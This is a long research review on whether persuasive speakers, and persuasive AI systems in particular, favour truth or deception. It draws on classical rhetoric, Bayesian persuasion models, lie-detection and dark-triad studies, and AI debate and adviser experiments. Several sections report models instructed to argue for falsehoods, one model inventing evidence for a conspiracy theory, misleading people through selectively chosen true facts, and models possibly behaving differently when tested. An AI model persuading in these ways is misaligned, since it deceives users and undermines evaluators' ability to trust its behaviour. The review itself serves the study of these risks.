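Quintilian considers the objection that people criticised the characters of Demosthenes and Cicero, the most famous orators of Greece and Rome. He defends both men, then says that even if they lacked perfect virtue, they were great speakers who fell short of the ideal. He calls Cicero a perfect orator in the everyday sense, but reserves the strict sense for someone who may never have existed. If someone found a supremely eloquent bad man, Quintilian would still refuse to call him an orator, just as he wouldn't call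 a man brave merely for being quick with his fists.

This makes his claim partly true by definition. An eloquent bad man will still win over juries, even if he doesn't count as an orator. Likewise, learning that a persuasive AI isn't an orator in the strict sense doesn't help someone decide whether to trust it.

Quintilian also lets his good man deceive people. He says a good man may hide the truth from a judge for an honourable reason, and that it is right to lie to a sick child for the child's own good or to a murderer to turn him away from his victim. If a man is on trial for plotting against a tyrant and really did it, Quintilian expects the orator defending him to use falsehood as readily as an advocate with a bad case would.

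This is hard to reconcile with Quintilian's claim that insincerity always shows. If it does, an orator who lies will stumble and his client will be convicted. But if a good man can learn to lie without stumbling, a bad man presumably can too. Quintilian's orator would also fail Anthropic's honesty standard for its models. So even if good character made speakers more persuasive, listeners couldn't assume that a persuasive speaker was telling the truth.

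### What the two claims predict about AI systems

If truth is easier to argue for, a persuasive AI should tend to make true claims when its listeners can check what it says and an opponent can reply. The AI also has to be free to choose what to argue for. A system that a company has told to sell a particular pension can't switch to a better one, although true statements about that pension may still work best. Experiments are needed to find out how large truth's advantage is and whether it survives when the AI knows much more than its listeners.

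If a good reputation makes an AI more persuasive, an AI with a long record has a reason to be honest, because one lie could make people doubt everything it says later. This reason applies only if people discover lies and connect them with the right system, and if the system cares whether people will believe it later. The chance of discovery also matters. Suppose a lie would gain the system 5 extra sales today, but discovery would lose it 100 later sales. Lying would then increase its expected sales if the chance of discovery were below 5%.

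Unlike Isocrates's fellow citizens, an AI model may talk to millions of people who never compare what it told them, and its developer may replace it before anyone discovers its lies. The developer's reputation outlasts the model, so the developer may have a stronger motive than the model does to prevent lies that users would discover, but that motive doesn't extend to lies that nobody would trace.

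Both claims therefore depend on someone being able to find out what is true, but at different times. For truth to win an argument, someone has to check the claims before the listener decides, while reputation can keep a speaker honest even if the check comes years later, as long as the speaker still has something to lose. A person who asks an AI whether a complicated bridge design is safe may be able to rely on a second AI to find the flaws before construction starts. If she can't, and the bridge would take 30 years to fail, the first AI's concern for its reputation is unlikely to protect her.

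## The view that persuasion favours the unscrupulous, and what studies of people show

The optimists' arguments depend on listeners being able to find out what is true. Pessimists think that listeners often can't, or don't try, and that this gives an advantage to speakers who don't care about the truth or about their listeners.

### The cook and the doctor

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates gives an early version of the view that persuasion favours the unscrupulous. He imagines a jury of boys, or of men as foolish as boys, judging whether a cook or a doctor better understands healthy food. The cook offers whatever tastes best, and Socrates expects him to win and the doctor to starve.

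In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates calls cookery a kind of flattery because it aims at pleasure and ignores what is best for people. It imitates medicine, which does look after the body. He thinks rhetoric similarly imitates justice, which looks after the soul. A flattering speaker tells jurors what they enjoy hearing, and they mistake it for justice.

The cook doesn't have to lie to have an advantage over the doctor. Even if he sincerely believes that honey cakes are good for children, he can always recommend the most pleasant food, while the doctor can recommend it only when it is also healthy. A politician who promises lower taxes and better hospitals has the same advantage over one who explains that voters may have to choose between them, even if he has never worked out the costs and believes what he says.

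A flatterer has no advantage when the truth is pleasant, as when a doctor tells a patient that a lump is harmless. A doctor can also learn to make hard advice easier to accept, as Gorgias says he did for his brother's patients. Socrates himself says that flattery can't explain the real nature of what it offers, so a jury that asked the cook why his cakes were healthy might soon see that he didn't know. The jury in his example is made up of boys, though, and they may not think to ask.

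### The liar's wider choice

A more general argument for the pessimistic view is about lying. Suppose two equally skilled speakers want the same listener to believe the same claim, $B$. One of them will say anything, so he can choose from the whole set of messages $M$. The other refuses to lie or mislead, so she can choose only from the honest messages $H$, which are part of $M$. If $p(B \mid m)$ is the probability that the listener believes $B$ after message $m$, then

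$$\max_{m \in M} p(B \mid m) \;\ge\; \max_{m \in H} p(B \mid m)$$

because the unscrupulous speaker can always send the honest speaker's best message if nothing works better. For example, an honest description of a used car might persuade 30 of every 100 buyers to pay the asking price, while a false story about one careful owner persuades 45. The unscrupulous dealer tells the story. If the story had persuaded only 20, he would have given the honest description and sold as many cars as his honest rival.

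The argument doesn't show how large the liar's advantage is. It also compares only speakers of equal skill, and an honest speaker who understands her listener may be more persuasive than a liar who doesn't.

The inequality's most doubtful assumption is that a message has the same effect whoever sends it. A buyer will probably react differently to hearing about the careful owner from a notorious dealer than from her sister. If listeners take into account what a speaker is willing to say, then $p(B \mid m)$ is different for the two speakers, and the liar may do worse even when he sends the same message.

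### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives an example that makes this precise. A prosecutor wants a judge to convict, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The law requires the prosecutor to report the full result of his investigation truthfully, but he chooses which witnesses to call, which forensic tests to run and what to ask the experts.

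Suppose there are 100 defendants, 30 of them guilty. Without any investigation, the judge thinks each has a 30% chance of being guilty, so she acquits them all. If the prosecutor investigates thoroughly, the judge learns the truth about each defendant and convicts the 30 who are guilty.

He can do better by designing a weaker investigation. It should give the result "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for some share $q$ of the innocent ones. When the judge sees that result, the probability of guilt is

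$$\Pr(\text{guilty} \mid \text{result "guilty"}) = \frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7q}$$

She convicts if this is at least 0.5, which allows $q$ to be as high as 3/7. At that value, the investigation returns "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and the judge convicts all 60. She knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions and that half of the people she convicts are innocent, but she still convicts because even odds of guilt meet her threshold.

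Now suppose the prosecutor can report anything, whatever he finds, and the judge knows this. If some report would make her convict, he would send it in every case. She would then learn nothing from it, so her estimate would stay at 30% and she would acquit everyone. If she instead believed everything he said, he would call every defendant guilty and she would convict all 100.

| What the prosecutor does | What the judge does | Convictions per 100 | Correct verdicts per 100 |
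|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't investigate | Goes by the 30% rate | 0 | 70 |
| Investigates thoroughly, reports truthfully | Weighs the result | 30 | 100 |
| Investigates selectively, reports truthfully | Weighs the result | 60 | 70 |
| Says whatever suits him | Knows he may be lying | 0 | 70 |
| Says whatever suits him | Believes everything | 100 | 30 |

Whether being unscrupulous helps a persuader therefore depends on the listener. Freedom to lie raises the number of convictions from 60 to 100 if the judge is credulous, but lowers it to 0 if the judge knows the prosecutor is free to lie. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that a persuader who must report truthfully gains at least as much from a rational listener as he would under any other rules of communication. A prosecutor who cares only about convictions should therefore want the law to stop him from lying if the judge is rational.

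Listeners are often unsure whether someone can lie to them. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models a reader who can't tell whether a report is official or written to suit an interested party. In the prosecutor's case, the number of convictions falls suddenly from 60 to 0 once the share of official reports drops below 4/7, or about 57%. If 80% of reports are official and he writes "guilty" on the rest, he can still get 60 convictions, as long as the official investigation is stricter and finds only 2/7 of the innocent defendants guilty. If only half are official, the judge sees "guilty" for the 30 guilty defendants and 35 innocent ones, even if the official investigation never makes a mistake. A defendant reported guilty then has a 46% chance of being guilty, so the judge acquits everyone.

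The example also shows that persuasion can be very one-sided without a lie. The selective investigation produces twice as many convictions as a thorough one, even though nothing in the reports is false. The judge gains nothing from it, since she would also get 70 verdicts right if she never heard from the prosecutor. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention tobacco companies, which commission outside studies of the health effects of smoking. They may find it hard to suppress a result, but they can limit how precise the studies are. An AI system could similarly choose which facts to look up and then truthfully report what it found.

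Whether the prosecutor is honest depends on what the judge knows. If she understands how he investigates, she correctly concludes that a "guilty" result means a 50% chance that the defendant is guilty, but if she thinks he investigates thoroughly, she will take the same result as proof. A prosecutor who relies on that mistake is trying to create a false impression, so he is dishonest even though his reports are true.

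A measure based on average belief would not detect the prosecutor's success. The judge's belief rises to 0.5 in 60 cases and falls to 0 in the other 40, so its average is still 0.3. Over many cases, no speaker can shift the average belief of a rational listener who starts with an accurate estimate and understands how the speaker chooses messages. If an AI raises a juror's average belief in guilt above the true rate, the juror does not meet all of these conditions.

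Kamenica and Gentzkow also compare persuaders by how close their preferences are to the listener's. Those with closer preferences do better by their own standards, although they may pass on less information. This supports the optimists' view, since a persuader who wants what the listener wants has less need to overcome resistance.

### How well people recognise lies

These results assume a very capable listener, one who understands how the information was produced and responds to it rationally (Kamenica 2019). The judge has to know how often each result would appear for guilty and for innocent defendants. *Bayesian persuasion*, an economist's post on the forum LessWrong, applied the model to persuasive AI and drew the objection that in most cases it is practically impossible even to define the set of possible states of the world. Someone who asks an AI whether to change careers, for example,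 can't list everything that might be true, let alone work out how likely the AI would be to give the same advice in each case.

Real listeners seem to fall between the rational judge and the credulous one. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined many experiments in which people judged whether a speaker was lying. The judges were right 54% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. They believed 61% of true statements and 53% of lies, so lying made a speaker only 8 percentage points less likely to be believed. If half of all statements were lies, about 46% of the statements these judges believed would be lies.

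Bond and DePaulo don't regard people's ability to tell lies from truths as trivial. The gap between how judges rate lies and truths is about 0.4 standard deviations, a little larger than the typical effect in social psychology. But it is far too small to cancel out the advantage of a lie that is much more appealing than the truth. They also found that people tend to think whoever they are interacting with is honest, which helps liars. People look more deceptive when they are motivated to be believed, which may hurt liars, though presumably it may also hurt honest people with a lot at stake, such as innocent defendants.

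Some people are much easier to believe than others. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, an analysis by Bond and DePaulo found that almost nobody detects lies well, including people experienced with liars, but that speakers differ a great deal in how easy they are to read. Whether others call someone a liar depends heavily on how credible he seems, and less on whether he is actually lying.

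An honest-looking person is more convincing whether he tells the truth or lies, which on its own fits the neutral view. But persuasiveness could still be linked to bad behaviour if people who are easily believed are more tempted to lie. Suppose listeners believe 70% of the lies that honest-looking people tell and 30% of the lies that shifty-looking people tell, and that a fraud is profitable only if more than half of its targets believe it. Fraud would then attract only honest-looking people, because their persuasiveness made it profitable and not because bad character had made them persuasive.

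Ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016), in *Can Ordinary People Detect Deception After All?*, argue that people are better at detecting lies than the usual experiments suggest. They think people register lies accurately in unconscious reactions, but often don't act on them because calling someone a liar can damage a relationship or a reputation. They expect people to do better when a mistake would be dangerous, or when making an accusation would do them little harm. Their article is an opinion piece and doesn't show that someone about to hand over her savings would be hard to fool, but it gives a good reason not to assume she would be as easy to fool as a volunteer watching strangers in a laboratory.

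### The charming psychopath

The familiar character of the charming and brilliant psychopath or confidence man also supports the pessimistic view. Psychologists study such people by measuring three traits they call the dark triad. Machiavellianism is a cold willingness to manipulate others, narcissism is a sense of superiority and a need to dominate, and psychopathy combines superficial charm with a lack of remorse and often with impulsive or criminal behaviour.

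*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) tested two opposite ideas about how intelligence relates to Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The "evil genius" hypothesis is that very intelligent people are more likely to exploit others, perhaps because they are better at avoiding the consequences. The "compensatory" hypothesis is that less intelligent people turn to manipulation because they can't succeed by other means. Across 48 samples with 10,313 people, the average correlations between intelligence and the three traits were between −0.05 and 0.03. A correlation of 0.05 would account for only a quarter of one percent of the variation between people, so the results gave little support to either hypothesis.

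Michels (2022), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, reached a similar result with 143 studies. The correlation with intelligence was about −0.08 for psychopathy, based on more than 34,000 people, and about 0.02 for both Machiavellianism and narcissism, based on far fewer. The slight negative correlation for psychopathy came from the part that includes impulsive and criminal behaviour, while the part that includes manipulation and superficial charm had no relation to intelligence. Verbal intelligence, which might seem the most useful kind for a persuader, gave much the same results as other kinds.

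The averages could hide differences between groups. O'Boyle and colleagues found a small positive correlation between Machiavellianism and intelligence among students (0.08) and a small negative one among other adults (−0.04). They suspect the link might be strong in jobs where success depends on handling people, which would include many jobs that involve persuasion. Michels also pooled the original data from seven studies of psychopathy, with 966 people, and the correlation was −0.32, much further from zero than in the main analysis. He puts more trust in the larger analysis but can't fully explain the difference.

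A greater difficulty is that intelligence isn't the same as persuasive skill. A brilliant mathematician may be hopeless at selling insurance. Evidence about social skills is more relevant. O'Boyle and colleagues cite a review by Jones and Paulhus, which concluded that Machiavellianism is unrelated to emotional intelligence or to the ability to infer what others are thinking. Michels points out that researchers often assume that people who tend to manipulate others are also good at it, although there is little evidence for this. The assumption confuses propensity with capability, since a person may lie often and rarely be believed.

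Some evidence supports the view that persuasion favours the unscrupulous. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) mentions research in which people found Machiavellians charming and astute, at least at first, and saw narcissists' confidence and energy as good qualities in a potential leader. A good first impression is very useful for persuading a stranger once, but it may be less useful at work, where colleagues have years to find out what someone is like. The meta-analysis combined 245 samples with 43,907 people and found that those higher in Machiavellianism and psychopathy did their jobs less well. Job performance covers much more than persuasion, but if ruthless people could talk their colleagues and customers into almost anything, one would not expect them to do worse at work.

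Psychologists' measures of dark traits may also miss the best manipulators. Most of the studies that O'Boyle and colleagues reviewed relied on self-reports, and the team warns that people may answer in ways that make them look good. A skilled deceiver who sees what a question is for may deny using people and score as low on dark traits as a decent person. Many studies of psychopathy also use prisoners, which leaves out criminals who were never caught. Both problems would make ruthless people seem less able than they are. The near-zero correlations are therefore good evidence against a strong general link between bad character and intelligence, but only weak evidence against a link between bad character and persuasive skill.

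### Emotional skill in good and bad people

Côté, DeCelles and colleagues (2011), in *The Jekyll and Hyde of Emotional Intelligence*, measured how well people knew how to manage emotions, a skill closer to persuasion. In their first study, people played a game in which each player's interest conflicted with the group's. Those who cared more about being moral behaved more generously, and this link was stronger among people who knew more about managing emotions.

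Their second study looked at harmful behaviour at work. Government Executive's *The Dark Side of Emotional Intelligence* (2014) reports that university employees completed a survey about their Machiavellian tendencies and a test of how well they understood strategies for managing emotions. More Machiavellian employees treated their colleagues worse, and this link too was stronger among those with more emotional knowledge.

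The Association for Psychological Science's *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde* contrasts these findings with a popular book from the 1990s that equated emotional intelligence with good character. Côté said that some studies support that idea and others suggest the opposite. His own results suggest that the skill strengthens whatever tendencies a person already has. Nagler et al. (2014) noted that earlier research had found no overall link between socio-emotional intelligence and emotional manipulation, but concluded that people with dark personalities do use this intelligence to manipulate others emotionally.

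A skill that works in this way can be dangerous without being a sign of bad character. Suppose an office has 20 schemers and 20 decent employees, and half of each group has high emotional skill. Each unskilled schemer humiliates a colleague 3 times a year, each skilled schemer does so 9 times, and each decent employee does so once, whatever their skill. Schemers are equally common among the skilled and the unskilled, so knowing that someone is skilled doesn't help predict whether they are a schemer. But the skilled schemers, a quarter of the staff, are responsible for 90 of the 140 incidents each year.

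### Why swindlers seem so persuasive

Someone who knew that office only from its complaints would conclude that emotional skill and cruelty go together. Most people learn about swindlers in a similar way, because they hear mainly about the ones who did a lot of damage. A man who tries to sell a bridge he doesn't own and fails is soon forgotten.

Suppose there are 1,000 honest salespeople and 1,000 swindlers, and 50 people in each group are brilliant persuaders. Newspapers report on 40 of the brilliant swindlers, 10 of the other swindlers and 10 of the brilliant honest salespeople. A reader who relies on the newspapers knows of 50 swindlers, and 80% of them are brilliant. She also knows of 50 brilliant persuaders, and 80% of them are swindlers. In fact, 5% of swindlers are brilliant, and a brilliant persuader is equally likely to be honest or a swindler.

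Famous examples can mislead researchers too. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley described psychopaths with "good intelligence" in case reports from 1941, and Michels finds that most studies of psychopathy and intelligence refer back to those reports. A few such cases show that someone can be both psychopathic and clever, but not that the combination is common. Government Executive uses Hitler to illustrate the dangers of emotional skill. According to one observer, his displays of emotion made his followers stop thinking critically. His example shows how much harm a persuasive person with terrible aims can do, but not what aims persuasive people are likely to have.

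There is also a bias in the other direction, because the most successful swindlers may never be discovered and so never appear in newspapers, prisons or case reports. Nobody knows how many there are, so well-known swindlers are poor evidence either way, and correcting for the famous cases doesn't establish that persuasive skill and honesty are unrelated.

Reports about AI are likely to have the same problem. Journalists will cover a chatbot that talks someone into a disastrous decision, but usually not one that tries to and fails, or one that talks a user into seeing a doctor.

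### How AI systems differ from people

Even perfect evidence about people would be an uncertain guide to AI. A salesman's character is usually largely formed before his first sales course, which may hardly change it. A model gets its character and its persuasive skill from the same training, so the two might be closely linked in models even if they are unrelated in people. Experiments that train models to persuade can test this directly.

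One model can also play many characters. People's personalities stay roughly the same from one week to the next, so a psychologist can give someone a questionnaire on Monday, test his persuasiveness on Friday and assume that both results describe the same character. A model can write as a careful doctor in one conversation and as a fraudster in the next, if its prompts ask for that and its training allows it. If researchers measure its honesty when it is acting as a helpful assistant, and its persuasiveness when they have told it to win an argument by any means, the two scores may describe different characters played by the same network. To find out whether honesty and persuasiveness go together, researchers would have to measure both under the same prompts, then repeat the comparison under different ones.

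There are also far fewer models than people to compare, and the models are less independent of one another. The 10,313 people in O'Boyle and colleagues' review had different parents, schools and experiences. Advanced models come from a small number of companies, which train them on overlapping collections of text, and a new model often inherits much from the one before. Thirty models from five companies may therefore be closer to five independent cases than to thirty. Holding a million conversations with each model would measure those thirty very precisely, but it wouldn't increase the number of models being compared.

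Listeners also have different clues and incentives with an AI. Bond and DePaulo found that people judge lies more accurately when they can hear them than when they can only see them, which suggests that speech carries useful clues. A text conversation with an AI provides neither a voice nor a face to judge. But if ten Brinke and colleagues are right that people often suppress their suspicions to protect a relationship, they may be readier to voice them to an AI, since doubting a chatbot doesn't risk a friendship. That would help only if they had suspicions in the first place, and the unconscious reactions that ten Brinke and colleagues describe are reactions to other people.

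Outsiders can put an AI model through the same conversation 10,000 times, with small changes, to see when it starts to lie, which they can't do with a salesman. The developer can also publish the instructions the model works under. If the tests were reliable, and the model didn't behave differently when it detected them, listeners would have grounds to treat it like the prosecutor whom the law forbids to lie. A developer that wanted its model to persuade well-informed people would then have a selfish reason to make it honest and to let others check. Testers would also have to examine what the model looks for and what it leaves out, because the prosecutor got 30 innocent people convicted without lying, by choosing what to investigate.

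## Whether true claims are easier to argue for

Optimists expect a speaker to persuade more people of a true claim than of a false one, while pessimists expect many listeners to miss the difference. Experiments on whether true claims are more persuasive have given mixed results.

### A mathematical model of debate

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey analyse a simple kind of debate called a feature debate. The world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the true answer to the judge's question depends on some of them. Two debaters who know every value give answers $a_1$ and $a_2$, then take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed $N$. The debaters never lie about a feature, because Kovařík and Carey assume that the opponent would point out the lie and the judge would check it.

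The judge ends with an estimate $\hat{f}$, which is the answer she expects given the features she has heard about. The first debater's reward is

$$u_1 = |\hat{f} - a_2| - |\hat{f} - a_1|$$

and the second debater's reward is the negative of this, so each wants an answer closer to the judge's final estimate than the other's.

If the true answer depends on at most $N$ features, the honest debater wins, because either debater can reveal all of them without the other's help. If it depends on more, the honest debater may lose. Suppose a climbing frame is safe only if all ten of its bolts are sound. All ten are sound, but the judge starts out giving each bolt a 50% chance of being sound. In a debate with three turns each, the honest debater can show that three bolts are sound, which raises the judge's estimate that the frame is safe from 0.1% to 0.8%. Her opponent says that the frame is unsafe,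 describes only its paint, and wins. With ten turns each, the honest debater would win.

This judge is naive because she doesn't ask why the debaters revealed what they did. The judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom example would notice that the opponent never named a bad bolt, even though one would have proved his case.

A dishonest debater can also waste the honest debater's turns. For example, he might truthfully say that the manufacturer recalled the bolts, and she would then have to use a turn to explain that the park has already replaced them. Kovařík and Carey show that some misleading points may take several turns to answer.

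The model is kinder to the truth when each argument is a separate piece of evidence, like the pros and cons of a car. If $p$ is the judge's final probability that the car is reliable, then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + E_{\text{for}} - E_{\text{against}}$$

where $b_0$ reflects her starting belief and each $E$ is the combined strength of that side's $N$ best arguments. Even here, a short debate can mislead. Suppose there are ten arguments of strength 1 that the car is reliable and three of strength 2 that it isn't. A judge who starts at 50% and hears all thirteen ends at 98%. After three turns each, she has heard arguments worth 3 on one side and 6 on the other, and her estimate is 5%. A truth that rests on many small facts therefore needs a patient listener.

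### Persuaders with and without an opponent

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate with language models, using questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judges couldn't. Each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one. The debaters argued for three rounds and could quote from the story. A program marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the text.

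| | Human judges correct | AI judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| One consultant | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |

The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, and the judge didn't know when. Debate raised accuracy by 28 percentage points for both human and AI judges, while consultancy raised it by 18 points for humans and 6 for AI.

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were, for example by having a model write up to 16 versions of each argument and letting another model, which hadn't read the story, pick the most convincing. They measured persuasiveness by how often judges sided with a model, regardless of which answer was correct. More persuasive debaters made the AI judge more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. In debates, the extra skill helped the debater with the right answer more than the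 one with the wrong answer. For consultants, the team suggests the models' earlier training had already made them good at defending correct answers, so searching for convincing arguments mainly helped them defend incorrect ones.

The same increase in skill can therefore make people's beliefs more or less accurate, depending on whether someone argues back. This is good evidence for Irving and colleagues' proposal to train AI through debate, but it doesn't show that persuasive models are more truthful when they talk to someone without an opponent.

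Later studies also mostly found that debate helps people more than consultancy does, though often by a smaller margin. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while a consultant who was right half the time lowered it by 1.3%.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) accounted for judges' prior beliefs. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%, while consultancy left it at about 50%, though the debate judges started lower and so had more room to improve. Weaker AI judges didn't improve. The AI judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment did improve, perhaps because they were about as capable as the debaters and lacked only access to the story.

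Consultancy may also be an unfair comparison, since the researchers make the consultant argue for a false answer half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) avoids this by comparing debate with a consultant that doesn't have to defend an answer it would reject. *Confirmation bias* (2025) studies "open" consultancy, in which the AI chooses its own answer. A judge who trusts an open consultant will usually be right if the AI is knowledgeable and honest. Results from forced consultancy may therefore make everyday AI advice look worse than it is, though they are a better guide to what would happen if the AI tried to mislead the judge.

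### Arguing for what a model already believes

A debater with the wrong answer may not know it is wrong, so comparing true claims with false ones doesn't always compare honesty with lying. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, looked at questions with no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. They asked four models each question five times and treated a model's most common answer as its belief. They dropped any question on which a model changed its answer when the question was reworded, which left 145 of 300.

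The models then debated each other before a fifth, weaker model. All four won more often when they defended the answer they had given beforehand. This fits Quintilian's claim that insincerity shows, but a simpler explanation is that the judge shared the models' views. For example, the four models consistently put obeying the law ahead of keeping a promise. If the judge did too, the debater who argued for obeying the law would tend to win however well it argued. In repeated trials of the same question, the judge chose the same side about 78% to 86% of the time, even though the debaters changed. Carro and colleagues think the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part.

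Another of their results supports this explanation. A different model compared the arguments without being told which ones matched the debater's belief, and it rated the arguments *against* that belief as clearer and more relevant. A model may need clearer reasoning to defend an unpopular position, and may still lose because the judge disagrees with it. No people judged these debates, so it is also unclear whether human listeners would react the same way.

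When the debaters took turns, the judge usually favoured whichever spoke second. Kovařík and Carey treat this as a warning sign, since a debate whose outcome depends heavily on the speaking order probably isn't tracking the truth.

Carro and colleagues also let the models choose which side to defend, after describing a judge who would disagree with the model's belief. The models often switched to the judge's side, but did so much less often when they had no description of the judge. So even if sincerity made them more persuasive, they often chose to argue for what the judge seemed to believe instead.

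### Advisers who are always right or always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which people talked to the same adviser several times. Each participant first answered 30 questions, mostly about physics and probability, and said how confident they were. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than a real one. Every question had two possible answers, and people got about half of the questions right.

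Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and could change their answers. In the first three experiments the adviser was the language model GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. On the first four questions it was always right, always wrong or, in the first two experiments, right half the time. On the fifth it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants found out the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback.

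The table gives the share of participants who adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question.

| | Average confidence beforehand | Adviser always right so far | Right half the time | Always wrong so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, feedback | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2, no feedback | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3, feedback | 95% | 67% | – | 21% |
| Experiment 3, no feedback | 95% | 38% | – | 48% |

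In the third experiment, the fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. Every adviser argued for a false answer to it, even those that had been right until then. Participants who got no feedback followed the adviser that had always been wrong until then in 48% of cases, and the one that had always been right in 38%. This difference could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that people prefer bad advisers. But the result suggests that without feedback, people can't tell good advisers from bad ones well enough to change how much they rely on them. Many also gave up a correct answer they had felt almost sure of.

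The first two experiments can also test the truth advantage, because the adviser's final answer was sometimes true and sometimes false. In the first, the adviser persuaded 76% of people when it argued for the truth and 82% when it argued for a falsehood. The second showed no advantage for the truth either. Jones and colleagues then combined conversations from all four experiments, using only those in which the adviser's record couldn't explain the result. In these, AI advisers persuaded people of true answers 81% of the time and false ones 71%.

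This advantage grew with the listener's confidence. The researchers estimate it at about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident in their original answer and 17 points for people who were 90% confident. Most of the change came from people whose original answer was right. The AI would talk about 82% of them out of it at 50% confidence and about 60% at 90% confidence. People who were wrong changed their answers at similar rates however confident they were.

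This isn't much protection for someone who asks an AI about a subject she doesn't know. Even when people were at least 90% confident in an answer, they were wrong 45% of the time. People who said they enjoyed thinking hard resisted persuasion better, but people who said they knew more about a subject did not.

In the third experiment, some participants saw only a one-line message with the adviser's answer and no reasons. Without feedback, true answers had no advantage in these messages on the first four questions (25% against 32% for false ones), but they did in conversations (81% against 48%). So something in the conversation helped people, and they weren't simply choosing whichever answer sounded more plausible. Perhaps it helped because they could ask questions that a false answer didn't fit.

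The truth advantage may arise partly because the AI sometimes gave up. Across the experiments, AI advisers conceded in 8% of the conversations where they had to defend a falsehood, but in only one of the 1,467 where they defended the truth. When Jones and colleagues excluded the conversations with concessions, the overall truth advantage fell just short of statistical significance, although it still grew with the listener's confidence. They warn that this exclusion could hide a real effect, because a model may concede when a listener argues well. GPT-5, the model in the fourth experiment, never conceded in 702 conversations, so this source of truth advantage may disappear as models get better at following instructions.

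### Human and AI persuaders compared

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. On the final question, human advisers succeeded 65% of the time when they argued for a true answer and 33% when they argued for a false one. GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time with true answers and 63% with false ones. The gap was 32 percentage points for the human advisers and 15 for GPT-5, but the difference between those gaps wasn't statistically significant.

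The human advisers were less successful when they defended false answers. When they argued against their own original answer, they succeeded 74% of the time if the answer they defended was true and 26% if it was false. When they argued for their original answer, the figures were 56% and 43%. They were also about as good at defending a true answer they had originally rejected as one they had accepted. So a true answer seems easier to defend, even for a speaker who didn't believe it at first.

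With AI advisers, the effect of truth is harder to isolate because the true answer was also the one the model would normally have given. The persuasive advantage of true answers might come from the model defending its usual answer rather than from their truth. If so, a model that had learned a falsehood in training might argue more persuasively for that falsehood than for the truth.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared truthful and deceptive persuasion. People took a ten-question quiz and earned more for correct answers, while a persuader tried to steer them towards the right or the wrong answer. Human persuaders also earned money when they succeeded. Quiz takers chose the answer backed by the AI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 89% of the time when it was right and 46% when it was wrong, compared with 85% and 35%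 for human persuaders.

These gaps overstate the advantage of arguing for the truth because they include people who would have chosen the right answer anyway. Suppose 70% of people would get a question right on their own. Then 70% would already agree with a truthful persuader and 30% with a deceptive one. Claude would have added 19 percentage points when it was truthful and 16 when it was deceptive, so its truth advantage would be 3 points rather than the full 43-point gap.

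This problem affects both kinds of persuader equally, so the comparison is still fair. Claude's lead over people was 10 points when both were deceptive and 3 points when both were truthful. The gap between truthful and deceptive persuaders was therefore about 7 points larger for people than for Claude, whatever share of quiz takers would have been right on their own. Part of this difference may be because almost everyone already followed a truthful persuader, which left Claude little room to do better. Still, it is consistent with the result from Jones and colleagues, and suggests that a more skilled persuader may depend less on being right.

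### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Earlier research found that conversations with AI can reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories. This could be because the AI is right, or because it is persuasive whatever it argues for. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then having an AI argue for or against it. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false.

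The first study used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when it argued for it. The difference between the sizes of these shifts wasn't statistically significant. The ordinary version of GPT-4o gave similar results, with a fall of 12.9 and a rise of 11.9. One participant in that study was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from planes to control behaviour, and 99% confident after the AI gave them invented evidence.

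The truth had one advantage that the averages don't show. In the first study, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. But people rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative and its arguments as stronger.

In their third study, Costello and colleagues instructed the AI to use only accurate arguments, whichever side it was on. Belief fell by 11.0 points when the AI argued against a theory, about as much as before, but rose by only 4.6 points when it argued for one. Requiring accuracy thus gave true claims an advantage that the earlier studies hadn't found. In the earlier model of persuasion, a persuader that can send any message in $M$ can support a false claim about as well as a true one, but the honest messages $H$ include more good arguments for true claims.

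Even under this instruction, the AI raised belief in theories, nearly all of which were false. About 6% of its checkable claims were still false, which may explain part of the effect. The AI could also have chosen true facts selectively, as the prosecutor did when he chose which tests to run.

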